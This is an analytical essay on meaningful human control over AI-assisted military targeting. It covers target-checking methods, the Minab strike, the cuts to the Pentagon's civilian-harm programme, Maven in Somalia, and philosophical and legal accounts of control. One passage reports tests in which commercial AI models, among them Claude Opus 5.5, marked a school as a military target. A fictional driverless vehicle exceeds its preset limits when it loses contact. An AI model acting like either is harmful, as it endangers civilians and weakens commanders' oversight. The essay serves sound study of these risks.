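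A checker also needs enough time to review the attack and some power over it. The intelligence officer who doubted the Belgrade target raised his concerns more than once, but he could not cancel the strike. One remedy is a veto. Another is a rule that the commander must answer every written objection before launch, which would leave the decision with her but ensure that she heard the doubt.

An outside reviewer needs both current information and the authority to stop a strike. Without that authority, a reviewer who has new images can only issue a warning, like those that commanders reportedly overrode before the Minab strike. A reviewer who can veto a strike but relies on an outdated file will approve a bad target in good faith.

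### Four ways to check a target

In target vetting, reviewers look for newer intelligence on a proposed target and check whether the evidence still supports the description in its file. They report any disagreement to the commander, who decides what to do. Because they start with the description, they may look mainly for signs that it is right.

Civilian-harm staff start by mapping the civilian surroundings of a proposed strike. They estimate who is likely to be there and look for a less dangerous way to carry out the strike, perhaps at another hour or with a smaller weapon. A reviewer who lists every school near a naval compound may find that the target file describes one of them as a barracks.

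A red team is a group that argues against a plan, partly by looking at it from the enemy's point of view. Its members identify the planners' assumptions and propose another explanation for the evidence. They work out what they would expect to see if that explanation were true, and someone then has to look for it.

Software can compare thousands of database entries and flag those that are old or contradict one another. The table applies all four checks to the depot example.

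| Check | What it might find at the depot | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Target vetting | New images show that the army has left | The effect of dust on the software |
| Civilian-harm staff | A market has opened next door | The effect of dust, unless they ask how often the software errs |
| Red team | Nobody has asked whether the software works in today's conditions | Anything its members lack the time or expertise to question |
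| Record-checking software | The report on the site is a month old | An error that appears in all its data |

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

In August 2021 the US military misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. The defence secretary ordered a reform plan the following January, and the Pentagon released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline at the end of September 2025. One objective was to reduce misidentification and the cognitive biases that contribute to it.

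The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, spent a year comparing the plan with what the department had done. By February 2025 the department had hired dedicated staff, issued a common policy and opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to supply expertise to the commands. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, and the Joint Special Operations Command had added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. The inspectors rated seven objectives mostly complete and four partially complete, but their appendix lists six and five, respectively.

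These ratings were generous, because an action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the responsible commands and offices had finished it or were on track to finish it, even late. The inspectors also found that the Joint Staff had promoted standard terms for levels of confidence in intelligence but had not standardized how much confidence a commander needs before treating a target as positively identified. This gap affects every kind of check, because without a threshold a reviewer can say that the evidence is weak but has no common standard to show that it is too weak. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had never required one. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a companion advisory, is classified.

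The programme then shrank without any announced decision to end it. In February 2025 the acting head of policy and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it severely. By March 2025 one command had given up most of its civilian-harm staff and duties. By April 2026 the defence secretary had still not announced a decision, but the steering committee had stopped meeting, the Army had halted funding for red-team instructors, and many staff had left or moved to other jobs. The department missed the deadline for all 11 objectives.

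The inspectors did not publish headcounts. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that about 200 people once worked on the mission, about 30 of them at the centre, and that the administration cut about 90% of the mission. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. People with direct knowledge of the cuts gave the Los Angeles Times similar figures.

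A calculation with an invented review time shows what a cut from ten people to one means for a list of 1,000 targets. At 15 minutes per target, the list takes

1,000 × 0.25 = 250 hours

Ten people could finish in 25 working hours each. One person would need 25 ten-hour days.

No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation attributed this to the staff cuts and to a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, so even a fully staffed team might not have seen the target. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts. A map of the civilian surroundings would at least have given reviewers a reason to look for schools.

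The inspectors reported warnings from military officials that the cuts would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. They recommended a plan to ensure the Pentagon complied with the laws requiring a civilian-casualty policy and the centre. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a plan, replying that the centre still had full-time staff and that the department had complied by designating the senior official the law requires, a step it took in 2018. The inspectors disagreed but could not compel him. Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader at a congressional hearing that the cuts broke the law, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*.

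Critics also questioned the inspectors' independence. Just Security notes that the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general and that his successor's past ties to the administration raised concerns, although many of the report's findings matched earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict. The centre's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Officials also refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress.

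### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it can reduce civilian harm by making attacks more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, looked for signs of this in Somalia. Airwars compared the two years before Maven's image-recognition software arrived there with the two years after, using the arrival date of December 2017 given by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the version of the investigation in The Intercept.

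| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed

153 × 25 ÷ 64 ≈ 60 civilians

This accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from roughly nine of 64 to at least 31 of 153, could be due to chance. If the risk per strike had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in four.

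Other changes could also explain the rise. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump lifted a rule for parts of Somalia that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. The Pentagon's count of strikes rose from 14 in 2016 to 35 in 2017, according to Type Investigations' *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign in Somalia* (2019), so the increase began before Maven arrived. Airwars's "before" period also includes about nine months under the looser rules.

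Accounts of US drone strikes in Somalia in 2018 suggest that checking was weak. One strike that year, on a vehicle near El Buur, killed a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) describes a military review that found the analysts had felt pressed to strike quickly and had disagreed about who was in the vehicle. An anonymous analyst who served in Somalia that year, quoted in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, recalled "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes".

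Airwars cannot separate Maven's effect from those of looser rules and weaker vetting, especially because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Its figures do not support the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer, but they do not show that it made them more dangerous either.

### When software checks the record

After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions look for reasons to disqualify a target, flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that people may have missed, and have already caught some anomalies. This is one anonymous account, and it is hard to judge how well the software works without knowing how many errors it misses.

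Whether such a check is independent depends on what the software reads. If it reads only the official database, it can detect that an entry is ten years old or that a description doesn't match its coordinates, but it cannot detect that a school has opened, because an outdated entry can still be consistent. If it also reads analysts' remarks in other systems, it could find a note like the one from 2019, mainly because the systems are now connected. Recent images would give it evidence that did not exist when someone wrote the entry.

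New images help only if the software interprets them correctly. UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets* describes tests in which Vals, a US evaluation company, asked commercial AI models to mark potential targets in satellite and drone images. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, an Albanian news report, gives the Minab results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of standard runs when given images from 2024 and 2025, one of which showed children on a playground. Results varied widely between developers. The models were not military systems, and asking a model to mark targets may make it more likely to mark some. The tests also did not measure how well a model can judge whether an existing entry is still correct, which is what a checker would need to know.

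To protect civilians, a check has to be a search for reasons not to attack, because a second look by software can also add targets. During a 2019 raid in Syria, according to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

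### The case against more checks

Checks take time, and a target may move or an enemy may strike first while reviewers work. This delay matters most for urgent attacks. It matters less for a fixed building that has been in a database for years, because staff can check it long before a war.

Software could also reduce the delay by choosing which records people examine. Suppose that two entries in a list of 1,000 are wrong, and that software using recent images flags 80% of wrong entries and 5% of correct ones. On average it flags

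2 × 0.8 + 998 × 0.05 ≈ 52 entries

If each flag took four hours to check, 50 analysts could check all 52 in little more than four hours, compared with eight days for the whole list. But fewer than two of the flags would point to real mistakes, so a commander who received them without the follow-up checks might soon learn to ignore them. The software would also miss one in five wrong entries.

Extra checks can duplicate work as well. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that commands had to develop much of their own civilian-harm guidance and training, and that the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. But military officials told the inspectors that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their usual duties to deal with the consequences. There are no good figures for either the duplicated work or the waste from misidentified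 targets. The Government Accountability Office recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set measures to evaluate the plan's effect, but the Pentagon declined.

The most troubling objection is that reviewers may relax because they expect someone else to catch the mistake. Suppose that one reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors. Two reviewers who work independently but less carefully do better than this only if each still catches more than

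1 − √0.2 ≈ 55%

Minab somewhat supports the objection, since analysts reviewed the site repeatedly without correcting the database, and some staff expected Maven to detect old information. But Hutchins's navigators also had overlapping duties and still caught nearly all their errors. They could see or hear one another's work, and some ships had an evaluator whose only job was to watch for mistakes.

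A target file could give reviewers some of the same advantage by recording who checked the entry, when, and against which image. A planner could then see whether five approvals were based on five separate pieces of evidence or on a single old photograph.

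## What the person who authorizes an attack must still know

Even when a target file records who checked each entry and against what, someone must read it and decide whether to rely on the people who did the work. This is usually the commander who authorizes the attack, and she may never have met the analysts, testers and reviewers involved. She cannot learn everything they know, but if she learns none of it, her approval adds nothing to their work. Accounts of human control differ on how much of their knowledge she must bring together herself.

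### At least one human

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for control. The tracking condition requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant moral reasons and to the facts around it. The tracing condition requires "at least one human agent", among those who design or use the system, who

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
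- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects.

Tracing comes from debates about moral responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident when it happens, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to a chain of people and machines.

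An example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggests that several people who each understand a part cannot satisfy the tracing condition together. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but don't feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take responsibility. The commanders do accept responsibility, but they overestimate the weapon. Although the two groups together meet both halves of the condition, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control, because no one person meets both halves "at the same time".

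In the depot example, even the first half is divided, because the engineer, the tester and the operator each understand only part of the problem with dust. The wording still requires one person who understands both the weapon's capabilities and its possible effects, so three people with partial understanding don't satisfy it. The commander could have telephoned the tester, which might have put her "in the position to understand", but she had no reason to call him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to guarantee that somebody is able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, and a commander who doesn't know there is anything to ask can't be that person.

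A conscientious tester who knows the software's limits and accepts his share of responsibility could also meet the condition from his laboratory while the commander attacks in dust. The tracking condition handles this case better. It borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a television viewer who sees Roger Federer reach match point in a Wimbledon final and concludes that he is the champion. Rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's final, so the viewer is right, but the viewer would have believed the same if Federer had lost. The depot commander is in the same position on the clear day, because she would have thought the error rate acceptable in dust as well.

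Tracking can take place anywhere in the system. A sensor or a sailor may detect the change, provided that the attack then changes too. On this account, facts about the day can stay spread across the system, but one person must understand what the weapon does and accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do this at present. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists six matters that a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. Hardly anyone is an expert in all six, which include the chance of civilians in the area, the enemy's ability to tamper with the software and the training of the operators.

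### Relying on people one cannot check

Epistemic dependence means relying on another person's knowledge without being able to check the grounds for it. In a 1985 article, *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig argued that anyone who knows much normally depends on others in this way. He proposed that if A has good reason to believe that B has good reason to believe something, then A has good reason to believe it too, even if A could not follow B's reasons. He pointed to a physics paper with about a hundred authors, none of whom could have done all the work. Someone who insisted on judging every such result personally would be less rational, because their own judgement would be worse than the experts'.

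A commander would be wrong to try to repeat the software tests herself. But Hardwig's principle requires her to have good reason to believe that the tester has good reason to believe the specific claim she is relying on. She can therefore rationally depend on the experts only as far as she knows what they examined. The depot commander has reason to think that the software passed its tests, but no reason to think that it passed them in dust.

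*Autonomous weapons*, a post by Merel Ekelhof on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, shows how far such dependence goes in practice. Ekelhof, who spoke with more than 50 people involved in targeting, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of the expected civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim point and the weather forecast. The pilot then flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release them, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves by satellite.

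The pilot will typically not see the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse the law. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already done this. On missions that arise at short notice, the pilot may not even know what type of target it is. Ekelhof therefore thinks it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot exercises meaningful control. She would instead ask how the military organization can ensure control over the critical decisions, which several people make at different times.

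Her account is strong evidence that requiring aircrews to have complete knowledge would rule out routine operations with crewed aircraft. It is weaker evidence that the routine is good enough, because the bomber crew that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade could have performed all these steps correctly. Ekelhof also mentions that planners may develop and approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Nobody can judge at that stage how the weapon will behave in that place, so someone has to do so later.

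The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) describes what the people in such a chain do together by distinguishing epistemic actions, which aim at knowledge, from kinetic actions, such as firing a missile. In his simplest example, an analyst studies video of a man digging and determines that he is planting a bomb, and an operator fires, relying on that determination. They share the aim that the man be killed if and only if he is known to be planting a bomb. Neither would have this aim if the other did not, and each knows that the other has it. When several analysts study the video and reach the determination together, Miller calls their work a joint epistemic action.

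People who share an end of this kind do more than divide up tasks. An analyst who wants the missile fired only if the man's purpose is known has a reason to mention doubts, and an operator who wants the same has a reason to wait for an answer. But "it is known" doesn't specify who has to know. In the example, Analyst wants Operator to know, so the person who fires does come to know the man's purpose, through Analyst's word. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) makes commanders the link between the analysts' knowledge and the operators' action in larger teams. He also expects analysts to reach their findings independently of the commander, and operators to refuse to fire if the attack would be unlawful. In Miller's account, several people share the inquiry, but the last of them must still know its result.

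The tester does not fit this account well. Miller argues that two robots in the roles of Analyst and Operator might not be acting jointly, partly because the first could identify the man whether or not the second was going to shoot. Likewise, the tester would have run his tests whether or not anyone attacked the depot. He and the commander could share a standing goal, such as preventing anyone from using the weapon in conditions where it fails, but the armed force would first have to make that goal part of his job and give him a way to contact the commander.

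### When approval is only nominal

Devitt asks more of the operator. In her view, meaningful control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and suited to its context. She compares an expert archer, who senses the wind and shoots during a lull, with a novice who shoots without considering the wind. The depot operator is aware of the conditions but doesn't know how they affect the weapon. Ekelhof's pilot may meet Devitt's standard for the weapon, if training has covered how the bombs are guided and the pilot therefore knows that cloud doesn't affect them. But the pilot still takes the target on trust.

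Another of Devitt's examples is a problem for trust of any kind. A soldier in a tank is about to fire at a building, guided by a data feed that has always been reliable. The enemy has taken over the feed and made it show civilians in front of the building so that she won't fire. By coincidence, civilians really are there. She has good reasons to believe this, but she is right only by luck. A source's good record therefore isn't enough if something has happened to the source since. Devitt suggests that a drone that normally combines its own image recognition with a human operator and other intelligence might have to abandon its mission if it lost contact and had only its own images left. For that to happen, a person or a system has to notice that the usual checks are missing.

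Elke Schwarz, of Queen Mary University of London, doubts that people in such systems can exercise moral judgement adequately. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz objects to the common assumption that weapons technology is simply a tool that people use as they wish. An operator of an AI targeting system works inside a network of sensors, software and displays that shapes what she notices and which options she considers. One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme intended to let crews of ground vehicles find and engage targets three times faster than by manual methods. The software presents a list of "objects of interest" from which the operator chooses, but it does not decide whether any of them is hostile. Schwarz argues that the limits such systems place on thought, knowledge and time leave less and less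 room for moral agency.

The Vincennes case partly supports Schwarz's argument, because the ship's displays helped mislead the crew, but it also suggests that better design can restore room for human judgment. The argument is most troubling for a commander who receives all her information through one system, because even the warnings about missing information then depend on what the system's designers thought to include.

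Bode's (2025) policy brief *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, uses the term "distributed agency" for a similar idea. The capacity to decide and act arises from the interaction of people and machines, and either may hold more of it. Placing a person at the end of an automated process gives only "the nominal appearance" of control. People tend to trust automated results over their own judgement, especially under stress, and focusing on the last step distracts from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

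Bode agrees with Ekelhof that control has to begin long before the launch, but her theory makes it harder to find out who has that control. Ekelhof can follow a target from one desk to the next and record what each person decides. If Bode is right, an organization chart won't show how much the software's suggestion influenced an analyst's finding, so someone has to study how the analyst and the software work together.

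On 16 September 2026, witnesses gave members of the US Congress a related warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike fits the warning, since senior commanders had approved it. A record of approvals cannot show whether commanders exercised control, because a commander who examines 100 targets and finds them all sound leaves the same record as one who would have approved anything.

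### Knowledge about the knowledge

A middle position between requiring complete knowledge and requiring only a signature is that the authorizer must know the state of other people's knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a similar view of airline pilots. A pilot can't avoid relying on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, but has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. The aircraft's designers must not make that check unduly difficult.

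For an attack, the authorizer would need the answers to four questions. The table applies them to the depot.

| Question | Answer at the depot | What the commander can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds each part? | The analyst knows the site, the tester the error rates and the operator today's weather | Contact them before the launch |
| How recent is it? | The evidence about the site is a month old | Ask for a new image |
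| What has nobody checked? | Whether the army is still there | Have someone find out, or wait |
| What would change the decision? | Dust, which pushes the error rate above 5%, or the army's departure | Ask the operator about dust |

With these answers, the commander does not need to know why dust confuses the software, or even the 15% figure. She asks the operator one question and calls off the attack. But the tester can name dust as a reason to stop only because he knows her 5% limit. A commander therefore has to tell the others how much risk she would consider too much before they can tell her what matters.

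The fourth question matters most. A commander who learns that her evidence is a month old still has to know whether a month matters, and it matters more for a depot that an army can empty overnight than for a runway. If she knows which facts would change her mind and looks for them, she is also no longer like the television viewer. Her approval on the clear day is not luck, because she would have refused if there had been dust.

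A list of the conditions the tester checked is safer for the commander than a list of known problems, which would leave out dust if he had never thought of it. She can treat anything missing from the list of tested conditions as unchecked. If she sees smoke over the depot and smoke is not on that list, she knows that she has no error rate for it.

The answers may also be wrong. Some Centcom staff, for example, wrongly believed that Maven would flag old data. It helps if each answer names a person who can confirm it. A commander may also have correct answers and attack anyway. If CNN's sources are right, those who approved the Minab strike had been warned that their records were badly out of date, so they had an answer to the second question. Having the answers is a minimum, and it protects nobody unless an answer that raises doubt has consequences, such as a rule that the attack waits until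 someone has resolved the doubt or accepted it in writing.

An armed force could test in exercises whether its commanders use such information. Suppose it gives a commander 100 targets, ten of which have a planted fault, such as an old record or unsuitable weather. If she approves all 100, the information made no difference to her decisions. If she approves the 90 sound targets and one of the faulty ones, she has caught nine of the ten faults, but her approval rate is still 91%. The number of faults she catches therefore distinguishes her from a careless colleague much better than her approval rate does.

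### What it costs in time

With invented figures, suppose that the commander at the depot needs two minutes to read the answers, one minute to ask the operator about dust and 20 minutes to get a new image. On the dusty day she stops after three minutes. On the clear day she needs

2 + 1 + 20 = 23 minutes

If the target is a building, the delay matters little. Ekelhof likewise notes that planned targeting takes time but allows more rigorous analysis, which can be worth the wait. If the target is a vehicle that will leave in ten minutes, the commander has to decide without the image or let the vehicle go. She can still rule out dust, because the tester wrote his list months ago and the operator is watching.

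Long lists are harder. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. If one person had approved them individually during that time, without a break, she would have had

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds for each

In practice, staff prepare such lists in advance and share the work. At three minutes per target, 1,000 targets take 50 hours, which five commanders could complete in ten hours each. But then each of them sees only a fifth of the risk. If one record in 500 wrongly describes a civilian building as a military one, as in the earlier calculation, the chance that a list of 200 contains at least one such record is

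1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Each commander's list probably contains no such mistakes, but the chance of at least one among all 1,000 is about 86%. Someone also has to know how the risk adds up across the lists and whether they draw on the same old database.

In air defence there may be no time to ask questions. Miller discusses a warship under attack by a large number of aircraft, with no civilians nearby. Its defences select targets and fire by themselves, after a short delay in which a person can intervene. The commanders' main decision is therefore whether to use the system in this way, and they have to answer the four questions before they switch it on. Miller accepts that the system might mistake an ally's aircraft for the enemy's. The arrival of allied aircraft would therefore change the decision, and whoever supervises the system has to watch for them as long as it is running.

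### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, think that participants in the debate demand too much supervision. Under "mission command", which many Western armies teach, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits and lets them decide how. Hepworth and colleagues want to treat autonomous machines in much the same way, and to replace the term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that constant oversight loses the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that it fails when an enemy disrupts communications. They credit Devitt with introducing the new term in 2023 for a scheme of instructions given in advance, like a patient's directions for future medical care.

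Their example is a fictional rescue. A commander sends a driverless vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital and picks one of three routes it proposes. He orders it to put concealment before speed, and to report back if its exposure rises too far or if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey. It slows down on a dusty track, which adds 2 to 3%, within the limit. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when he hears of it.

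His reporting limits specify in advance what would change the decision. This is an advantage over a system that only waits for someone to intervene, but a limit works only if the machine can detect when it has reached it. The vehicle in the story could measure both the dust and the delay, whereas the depot munition cannot detect when dust is making it unreliable.

Few people would object to the vehicle in the story going beyond its limit when communications failed, because it did so to save a life. A munition that lost contact and then exceeded its limit on false identifications would be doing something very different. For attacks, the commander would have to know beforehand what the weapon does when it needs permission and can't get it.

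The change of name also doesn't reduce what the commander has to know. Hepworth and colleagues assume that others trained, evaluated and certified the vehicle for this kind of mission months earlier, and say commanders would need realistic training with such machines to understand their limitations. A commander who supervises less must imagine, before the launch, the situations in which she would otherwise have intervened. Hepworth and colleagues also place accountability at the level of the military unit, which leaves open whether anyone in the unit understood enough.

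### What official texts ask, and of whom

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Training must ensure that both understand what a system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Anyone who authorizes, directs or carries out an attack with such a weapon must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive leaves much of the decision about what is appropriate to the people who apply it. Like Devitt, the Pentagon expects the people who use a weapon to understand its limits, but it does not expect this of only one person.

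In 2018, the United Nations group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons wrote, in a passage that Devitt quotes, that the operator would have to know the weapon's characteristics, be sure that they suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions and comply with the law. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the group has more recently adopted the term "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The term includes the surroundings, which the depot commander overlooked, but does not specify whose judgement has to fit them.

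The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980 already covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before its review conference in November 2026, the convention's expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). They may recommend a binding protocol, but states did not agree to negotiate one now.

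About 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to start formal negotiations failed because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a measure.

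The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would settle part of the knowledge condition in advance by excluding weapons whose behavior nobody can forecast, however experts and commanders work together. It would not help with a weapon like the depot munition, because the tester can predict its errors in dust but the commander does not expect them.
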